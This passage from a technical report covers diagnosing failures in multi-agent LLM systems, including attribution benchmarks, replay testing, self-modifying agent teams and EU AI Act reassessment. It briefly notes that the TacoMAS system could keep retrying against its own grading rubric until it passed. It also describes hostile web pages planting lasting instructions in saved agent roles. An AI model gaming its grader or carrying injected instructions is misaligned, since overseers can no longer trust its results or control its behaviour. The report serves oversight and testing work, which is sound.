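Yue and colleagues similarly distinguish a run in which the wrong node executed from one in which the right node never existed. They advise reading traces before rewriting prompts, since a better prompt is unlikely to fix the cause of either failure.

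The first two diagnoses overlap, because leaving a check optional is itself a design decision. Whether it was a bad one depends on how often the planner skips the check. If the planner skips it in 2 of 200 conflicts, the designers may reasonably accept the risk or tighten the rule, but if it skips it in 150, they relied on a check that ran only a quarter of the time.

One log can't supply that rate, so the company also needs a summary of many runs. Yue and colleagues propose a minimum reporting protocol for research papers that would serve here too. Its ten items are:

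- how the workflow is represented
- which parts of the structure may vary, and the rules for routing and stopping
- the models, tools and memory settings
- the cost of designing the system
- the cost of running it
- trace statistics, such as retries, failures, fallbacks and reasons for stopping
- measurements of the graph, such as its depth and how much it varies
- tests under disturbances, such as a failing tool
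- random seeds and the number of repeated runs
- an analysis of failures, with example traces

In the case of the missing fact-checker, the trace statistics are the most useful item, provided the company adds a count of conflicts in which the planner made no check. The protocol includes these statistics partly because hidden retries and fallbacks can make a workflow look better than it is.

### Kinds of failure

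An eight-event log takes a few minutes to read, but real logs can be much longer, and *MAESTRO* found that faulty runs often finish without any error signal. Researchers have therefore tried to classify failures and automate the search for their causes.

Cemri and colleagues published the best-known classification, the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy (MAST), in 2025. According to *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026), it organises 1,642 traces from seven frameworks into 14 failure modes in three groups: system design, misalignment between agents, and verification of the task. *Know the Shape, Find the Fault* (2026) reports that experts identified the modes by reading traces, and a language model then applied the labels at scale. The planner's skipped check would probably count as a verification failure.

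A label of this kind doesn't establish why a run failed, because successful runs can receive the same label. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) applied MAST to both failed and successful runs. With Gemini-3-Flash, incorrect verification appeared in 66% of failed runs and 14% of successful ones, so it's a useful warning sign. Repeated steps appeared in 71% of failed runs and 59% of successful ones, so an investigator who finds repetition in a failed run learns little about why it failed.

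MAST also fits some systems better than others. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) notes that MAST's examples came from systems whose agents share an orchestrator and a workspace. Some of MAST's failure modes, such as losing the conversation history, don't arise when each agent keeps its own context.

The taxonomy may also be useful before a system fails. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov report that predicting a configuration's likely failure modes from its specification alone "appears feasible". Their evidence is one small experiment, and one of the three cases they discuss didn't cleanly match any single MAST mode.

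### Finding the agent and the step

*Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (2025) introduced Who&When, the standard benchmark for locating the cause of a failure. It contains 184 failure logs from 127 systems, each labeled with the responsible agent, the decisive step and the reason for the failure. Automatically generated teams produced 126 of the logs, which average 9 steps. The other 58 come from Magentic-One, a hand-designed team, and average 29 steps. In the original tests, models identified the right agent a little over half the time but the right step about 13% of the time.

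The best method that analyses the log's structure is EMFA, from *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Liao, Zhai and colleagues, 2026). It maps which steps used information from which earlier ones, then traces back from the step where the failure became visible. It separately looks for loops in which agents repeat themselves without making progress. The two searches produce at most four candidate causes, and EMFA then uses a model to judge whether correcting each one would have made the run succeed. Without the search for loops, its accuracy at identifying the step that caused the failure fell from 50% to 33% on the short logs.

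In *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*, Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) asked newer models directly for the cause of each failure. The table gives the percentage of logs in which each method was right.

| Method | Agent, short logs | Step, short logs | Agent, long logs | Step, long logs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 29.1 | 19.1 | 12.0 | 4.2 |
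| 2025 baseline: one prompt with the whole log | 59.5 | 15.9 | 48.3 | 5.2 |
| EMFA, using GPT-4o | 66.7 | 50.0 | 74.1 | 32.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra, asked directly | 65.1 | 52.4 | 67.9 | 35.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.8, asked directly | 61.9 | 46.0 | 78.6 | 39.3 |
| Claude Opus 5, asked directly | 66.7 | 50.8 | 82.1 | 35.7 |

Methods for finding the step that caused a failure have improved a lot since 2025. The old baseline did worse than chance on short logs, and a strong model given a plain question now does about as well as GPT-4o using the full EMFA method. But the best methods still miss the step in nearly half of the short logs and about 60% of the long ones.

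The last three rows are not directly comparable with the others, because Zheng and colleagues seem to have tested on only part of the benchmark. Their percentages are consistent with about 63 short logs and 28 long ones, so Opus 4.8's lead over Opus 5 in step accuracy on long logs is a difference of one log. *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training* (2026) notes that the benchmark's agents ran on GPT-4o, an older model, and newer agents may fail in ways that are harder to spot.

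A model's internal activations may contain more information about where a run went wrong than its answers do. Zheng and colleagues trained simple classifiers on the activations of seven small open models, and the classifiers identified the step where the error occurred more often than any prompt did. For Qwen 7B on short logs, the rate was 47.6% for the classifier and 14.3% for prompting. The classifiers learned from labelled logs in the same benchmark, so part of their accuracy may come from learning where errors usually occur in a log.

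### Why better logs help only so much

Chen and colleagues built a second benchmark, TraceElephant, to test how much a more complete record helps in finding the cause of a failure. It has 220 failed runs from three systems, with inputs and settings recorded. An agent that could search the full record and knew the correct answer to the task named the responsible agent in 65.9% of runs and the step in 30.3%. With only the outputs, it named the agent in about 54% and the step in about 17%. The inputs and settings therefore nearly doubled its chance of finding the step, which is the strongest evidence for recording them.

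Accuracy also depended on when the failure began. In Magentic-One, the method found the step in 8% of failures that began in the first third of a run and 52% of those that began in the last third. That system's failures clustered near the start, often in the orchestrator's first plan, so the method was least accurate where failures were most common. An early planning mistake may have no visible effect until many steps later.

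Experts don't fully agree on the answers either. Before the annotators discussed their labels, their agreement was 0.72 for agents and 0.64 for steps, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. This is partly because "the cause" has more than one reasonable definition. Who&When defines it as the earliest step whose correction would have rescued the run. In the eight-event log that is event 4, because the planner would probably not have used a figure labelled 2025. TraceElephant defines it as the point where an agent explicitly responsible for catching the mistake fails to do so. That is event 5 if the planner is instructed to resolve conflicting figures.

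*ASCon* (2026) avoids the choice by allowing a failure to have several faulty agents and steps. This suits the example better, since the company would want to fix both the missing year and the missing check. An investigator can use an automated answer to decide where to start reading, but not to settle which agent to change.

### What a trace can't show

Even a perfect record can't show whether a fact-checker would have caught the client's wrong figure. Zhang, who raised the same problem about spawning, writes the effect of creating a sub-agent as

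E[R | G, spawn] − E[R | G, no spawn]

where R is the quality of the outcome, G is everything that had happened in the run up to that point, and E is the average over the ways the run could continue. Each run takes one branch, so its log contributes to one of the two averages and contains nothing about the other.

Comparing many logs can even lead to the wrong conclusion. Suppose the planner calls a fact-checker only for difficult reports. Difficult reports contain an error 20% of the time without the checker and 10% with it, while easy reports contain an error 2% of the time. In the logs, 10% of checked reports and 2% of unchecked ones will contain an error. The checker will appear to cause errors, although it halves the error rate for difficult reports.

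The comparison is possible if similar situations sometimes lead to one choice and sometimes to the other. For low-risk reports, the designers could have the harness decide at random whether to call a fact-checker, and record that the decision was random.

### Replaying a run with one decision changed

After a failure, the investigator can create the missing branch by replaying the run. In the example, they restore the state just before event 5, make the planner call a fact-checker, and let the agents continue.

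One replay proves little, because outcomes vary from run to run. Suppose the planner, restarted from the same point with nothing changed, picks the right figure 60% of the time. A single successful replay with a fact-checker added would then be weak evidence that the checker helped, since most replays would succeed without it. This is a realistic concern because Opus 5 teams often succeeded when Paliskara and colleagues reran them unchanged.

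The investigator therefore needs two sets of replays, one with the decision changed and one without. If the fact-checker raises the success rate from 60% to 95%, the sample-size formula for comparing two designs gives about 19 replays in each set. If it raises the rate only to 70%, each set needs about 350. The replays estimate how much the decision matters in that situation, but they can't establish what would have happened in the original run.

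Everything else has to stay the same, as in a comparison of two designs. Akhbari's vocabulary is a useful checklist because it divides a system into eight parts that a designer can vary separately: the agents, the operations available, the communication links and formats, the permissions, the shared state, the control rules, the starting conditions and the evaluator, which here is the test for whether a report counts as correct.

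The effect of adding a fact-checker is hard to isolate because the change introduces a new agent, new links and more computation all at once. Akhbari warns that an improvement attributed to a system's architecture may come from the extra search. A third set of replays could test this by leaving out the fact-checker and giving the planner the same number of additional tokens to reconsider the two figures. If the planner does as well as the system with the fact-checker, the company needs a more careful planner and may not need another agent.

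External conditions also have to stay the same across reruns. The harness should supply the saved versions of both web pages, and a dummy email tool should replace the real one so that the client doesn't receive dozens of reports. Some differences are unavoidable, since the fact-checker may open a page that nobody saved, or the vendor may have withdrawn the model version that the planner used.

Published gains from replay are still small. When Chen and colleagues let their method rerun a system from the suspected step, the method's accuracy in identifying the faulty step rose from 30.3% to 33.3%. Their replays mostly tested single steps, so more thorough replays might improve accuracy further. Another method, FAMAS, reruns the whole failed task many times and compares the runs statistically, which Liao and colleagues describe as resource-intensive. EMFA avoids these reruns by having a model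 predict whether a correction would have worked, but the prediction isn't tested experimentally.

A company can also test its records before a real failure occurs. *Know the Shape, Find the Fault* describes how the developers of AgenTracer, a small model that finds the causes of failures, made some of their training data by inserting faults into runs, so they knew the cause of each resulting failure. A tester could similarly plant a wrong figure in the web searcher's reply and ask a colleague to find where the error came from using only the log. If the colleague can't, the log is missing information needed to trace the error.

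### Storage, privacy and reading time

Recording exact inputs takes more space than it first appears, because each call to a model usually repeats the conversation so far. Magentic-One's runs in TraceElephant averaged 29 model calls. If 30 calls each add 2,000 tokens to the conversation, the new text comes to 60,000 tokens, but a log that saves every input in full holds

2,000 × (1 + 2 + … + 30) = 930,000 tokens

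or roughly 4 megabytes. That is trivial for one report, but a vendor with a thousand runs a day would add about 4 gigabytes daily. Storing each piece of text once and pointing to it from every event that used it removes most of the repetition.

Zhang's schema uses such pointers, mainly for privacy. A full log of the reporting system would contain a second copy of the confidential sales records, which anyone with access to the log could read. With pointers, the company can give an outside reviewer the structure of a run and withhold the text, but the reviewer then has less evidence. In Chen and colleagues' tests, removing only the inputs cut accuracy on steps from 30% to 19%. A reasonable compromise is to keep the text in a separate store with fewer readers and an earlier deletion date. That date should leave enough time to discover errors, since a client may take weeks to notice a wrong figure,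 and it must also comply with any period the law sets.

The main limit on finding failures is often the time it takes to read the logs. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) measured how many logs it takes to find each kind of failure in a collection of 3,211 failed runs. A random sample of 50 logs contained every broad category of failure and about 81% of the 26 specific types, but finding 99% of the types took 2,000 logs. A small team can therefore learn its system's common problems in a few days of reading but still miss the rare ones.

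Automated readers also cost money, because models have to process the long logs. *StepFinder* (Zhu, 2026) describes a lighter method that scores the steps without generating text, and reports that it takes 79% less processing time than the fastest method that uses a language model. A company could use a method like this on every failed run and reserve replays for the most harmful failures.

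## Reassessing a system whose structure changes after approval

A temporary fact-checker in the reporting system normally disappears when the run ends. Suppose the planner creates one with unusually good instructions and saves them to a file, and the harness offers the role again the following week. The role is now part of the template, although no designer wrote it and no assessor tested it.

Agents can also save a revised prompt, or write a small program and register it as a tool. A saved note such as "the trade journal is reliable, so skip the fact-checker" makes later runs repeat one run's routing choice. These changes matter more when later runs start from them. A saved fact-checker, for example, can affect every later report rather than just one. If a hostile web page influenced the saved text, that influence continues after the page is gone. To find such changes, an assessor can list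 every store that one run can write to and a later run reads.

### TacoMAS: changes that end with the query

*TacoMAS* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that rebuilds its team while it answers a single question. It starts with five agents, including a planner, a searcher and a verifier. After each round, a judge model scores every agent's contribution, and a controlling model writes advice into the agents' context for the next round. After every second round, if the answer still scores too low, the controller can also replace up to two agents and add or remove up to four links. A team can have at most 20 agents, and a query lasts at most 10 rounds.

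One question was about which kind of customer retention figure the software company Workday reports. The controller first replaced the calculator with a researcher. When the researchers kept citing secondary sources, it brought in more specialised searchers, until one that looked only at official filings found the answer.

Only the agent that delivers the final answer must stay in the system, and the paper presents this protection as an instruction in the controller's prompt. The software enforces the limits on each edit, but two updates are enough to replace the other four original agents. The settings also suggest at most five structural updates per query, yet the reported median for hard finance questions is ten, perhaps because the controller can request another update immediately. The controller also specifies each new agent's tools, and the listed constraints don't restrict which ones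 it can choose. A system with confidential data would need a separate rule limiting the tools new agents can receive.

TacoMAS doesn't test a structural edit before using it. The next round runs with the new team, and there is no rule for restoring the old team if the new one does worse. Xu and colleagues prove that the system tends towards a stable arrangement, but the proof assumes that each edit is more likely to help than to hurt.

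TacoMAS scored higher than all 20 methods it was compared with on four benchmarks, though none of the experiments measured safety. On financial analysis it scored 76.7%, compared with 53.9% for the next best method, and on office tasks 82.4%, compared with 65.1%. It's less clear that changing the structure produced these gains. On the planning benchmark, where TacoMAS led by 7.5 points, the median task involved no structural update. The controller also ran on a stronger model than the agents did. According to the appendix, the judge uses a grading rubric that may be the same one used for the final scores, in which case the system could keep trying until it passed.

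The system clears its memory between questions, so each question starts from the same template and an assessor can sample runs in the usual way. Xu and colleagues consider this a limitation because the system has to rediscover useful teams each time. They suggest a memory that carries structural lessons from one question to the next. Test results would then start to go out of date as soon as the system used what it had saved.

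### Roles with Rails: changes that persist

*Roles with Rails* (Ge and Guo, 2026) introduces SERO, a system that picks a small team for each task from a pool of role cards. Each card has a prompt, an area of expertise, a message format and a flag that can protect the role from deletion. During a training period, a controller can propose adding or removing one role per task, and the changes carry over to later tasks.

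Every change has to preserve five "contracts":

- **Capability:** at least one role remains for each required kind of expertise.
- **Communication:** the roles can still use one another's messages, and no two roles wait for each other.
- **Validation:** a role that can check the work remains available.
- **Aggregation:** a protected role still makes the final decision.
- **Output protocol:** the answer keeps the required format.

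If a proposed change passes, SERO runs the same task with the old pool and the new one, and calculates

R = s(new pool) − s(old pool)

where s is the score for the task. It normally keeps the change only if R is above zero, although it also accepts ties early in training on some benchmarks. Otherwise it restores the old pool exactly, along with its records of how useful each role has been.

A result on one task is little evidence for a permanent change. In a hypothetical example, a new role makes no difference, and the pools with and without it each have a 60% chance of solving a pass-or-fail task. The new pool will succeed where the old one fails in 0.6 × 0.4 = 24% of comparisons, so SERO would accept a useless role about one time in four. A role can also help on the tested task but do harm on others.

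Ge and Guo tested SERO on planning, table and olympiad problems. With Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite it averaged 66.5%, against 61.0% for the best alternative, and with GPT-4o-mini it led by 1.5 points. With the small open model Qwen3-8B, a fixed, hand-designed team did slightly better than SERO.

Little of the gain seems to come from changing the roles. When the researchers froze the pool of roles and kept the rest of the method, Gemini's scores fell by 0.3 to 1.5 points. The drop on the planning tasks was about 1.2 points, but SERO had not added or removed any roles in the full run used for that comparison, so a gap of that size can appear without any change to the pool.

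The evidence that careless changes do damage is stronger. With all three models, random edits to the pool gave lower average scores than a frozen pool. In one run with Qwen, the share of exactly correct plans was 0.6%, compared with 13.7% for the frozen pool. Pools can also accumulate unused roles. Three Qwen runs on table problems ended with 14 new roles in total, and SERO used none of them in the final evaluation. A reviewer would still have to read all 14, since SERO might use them on a later task.

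The contracts protect the system's ability to finish a task but don't cover access to tools or data. The reporting system would need a sixth contract to prevent a saved role from gaining any tool, link or data that its approved version lacks. Ge and Guo also rely on automatic task scores, which a sales report doesn't have.

### What the EU's AI Act requires

Approval rules usually depend on somebody being able to describe the system being approved. This is true of the European Union AI Act's rules for high-risk systems, such as software that ranks job applicants. Before selling such a system or putting it into use, the provider must complete a conformity assessment, which checks it against the Act's requirements. A team of agents that screened applicants would count as high-risk, although one that wrote a weekly sales report almost certainly would not.

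These duties don't apply yet. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, which amended the Act in July 2026, postponed them, citing delays in preparing technical standards and national oversight. According to the National Law Review, the starting date for stand-alone high-risk systems moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For AI in products such as medical devices, the date is now 2 August 2028.

The provider's technical documentation must describe the system's architecture, including how its software components build on one another. The system must also automatically log events throughout its life, including those that help to identify a "substantial modification". A substantial modification is a change that the initial assessment did not foresee or plan, and that affects compliance or alters the system's intended purpose. Such a change requires a new conformity assessment under Article 43(4), even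 if the current user keeps using the modified system.

The article makes an exception for systems that continue to learn after release. Changes to these systems don't count as substantial if the provider determined them in advance and included them in the technical documentation. Recital 128, part of the Act's explanatory introduction, describes this kind of learning as "automatically adapting how functions are carried out". Under the recital, the provider should also have assessed the changes at the start. Declaring that "the planner may create any role" would therefore not be enough, because nobody could have assessed every role.

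None of these provisions mentions agents that write their own roles. A role saved for later runs seems to fit the recital's description of learning, even though the model stays the same, but that is an interpretation. Changes that end with the run are easier to accommodate, as long as the original assessment covered both the starting team and the rules for changing it.

### How commentators apply the Act to agents

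CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) proposes that official guidelines list new tools, agent scaffolding and revised system prompts among the changes that may affect compliance. The Commission was still preparing its guidelines on substantial modification in June 2026, so the list has no legal force. CERRE is a think tank whose corporate members, including Apple and Microsoft, supported or contributed to the paper's series.

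In the paper's hospital example, four AI systems from different vendors pass results to one another. The first scores patients' risk before surgery, and its vendor updates it under an already approved change plan. The new scores are more accurate, but a ward alarm system that uses them to set its thresholds may now perform worse. The combination may have become riskier even though no single system has undergone a substantial modification. A company that controls all its agents can avoid this problem by assessing them as one system.

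Retesting everything after each change would be expensive. CERRE points to EU guidance on product rules, which lets a provider skip tests of anything a modification doesn't affect. That works well when the parts are separate, but in a chain like the hospital's, the provider may need to run tests to find out which parts the change affects.

CERRE also points out that a general-purpose agent with access to a company's systems could start doing high-risk work, such as comparing job candidates, even though no one deployed it for that. The Act's rule on changed purposes fits cases where a person decides to use a system differently, but it's unclear who is responsible when the agent makes that decision.

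### Testing a change in stages

Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, set a stricter standard for testing. If the wording of a prompt changes or an agent gains a tool, they write, "one is effectively testing a different agent". The Gradient Institute published their report with support from the Australian government. It covers systems in which one organisation controls every agent, and recommends four stages:

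1. simulations of simplified situations
2. tests in an isolated but realistic environment
3. a small pilot with extra human oversight
4. full deployment with monitoring.

If the results of one stage conflict with those of an earlier one, the organisation investigates before continuing. It can use the same sequence to assess changes to an approved system, moving low-risk changes through quickly. The report is guidance and has no experiment showing how many failures the stages catch.

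Reid and colleagues warn that extra oversight during a pilot can hide coordination problems that appear once that oversight is reduced. They also advise checking a grading model against human graders again whenever the topology, tasks or underlying models change. Otherwise, an apparent improvement after a structural change may come from grading errors on the new logs. To allow for the gap between simulation and reality, they suggest multiplying the simulated failure rate by a safety factor. With a factor of 3, for example, a 1% failure rate in simulation means planning for 3% in use. Choosing the factor requires judging how realistic the simulation is.

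### Naming the approved range

Since the planner can create fact-checkers, the reporting system's approval has to cover a range of structures. The range could be:

- the four named agents, plus up to two fact-checkers
- the star topology, with fact-checkers able to message only the planner
- a fixed set of tools for each role, which for fact-checkers means reading web pages
- the approved recipients and exact model versions
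- one file of saved fact-checking instructions, which only the harness can change.

After each run, software compares the realized graph with this range and flags any agent or link outside it. Revising a prompt doesn't change the graph, so the software must also compare tools, model versions and saved text with the approved copies.

How often the system uses each structure matters too. If the planner called a fact-checker in 5% of test runs and now calls one in half of all runs, the tests included few examples of a structure that is now common.

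Each new version should be compared with the last version that people approved in full. If ten changes each raise the leak rate by one percentage point, the total increase is ten points, but a test of ordinary size would probably miss each one-point increase if it compared the system only with the previous version.

| What the comparison finds | Response |
|---|---|
| A temporary structure inside the approved range | Record it and continue |
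| New saved instructions, with the same tools and links | Hold them back until they pass a retest |
| A large shift in how often agents use a route | Retest with the new mix of routes |
| A new model version | Repeat the full set of tests before using it |
| A new tool, data source, link, type of recipient or purpose | Seek a new approval before using it |
| A link or tool that the harness should have blocked | Stop, restore the approved version and find the fault |
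| More harm in a retest or in use | Reject the change, or roll it back if it is live |

### When the planner saves a fact-checking role

Suppose two sources give different figures for a competitor's sales. The planner creates a fact-checker with instructions to compare the competitor's own press release with a trade journal and give the year of each figure. The fact-checker works well, and the planner submits a request to save the role. The harness stores the request as a proposal, together with the run and events that led to it, but the next run still starts from the approved template.

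The proposed role can read web pages and message the planner, so it stays within the approved range. Only its instructions are new, so it needs a retest. Before the retest, a person reads the instructions and traces where they came from. The planner wrote them after receiving material from the web, so a line that calls one website authoritative may have come from that website.

The assessor then compares the saved role with the approved arrangement, in which the planner writes new instructions each time. Both get the same tasks, which include agreeing sources, conflicting sources and pages with hidden instructions. If the saved role catches at least as many wrong figures and causes no more harm, it moves to a pilot in which a person reads each report before the mailer sends it.

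If the planner also requests access for the role to query the company's sales tables, one agent would handle both confidential records and text written by strangers. That combination falls outside the approved range, so it needs a new approval even if the role performs well in tests.

Suppose the original role goes live and later starts approving wrong figures. To roll it back, the company has to restore the role file, the planner's prompt and any saved notes together, because a leftover note could still lead the planner to rely on the withdrawn role. The company also has to correct reports that have already gone out. It can find every report the role checked if each run's log records the template version.
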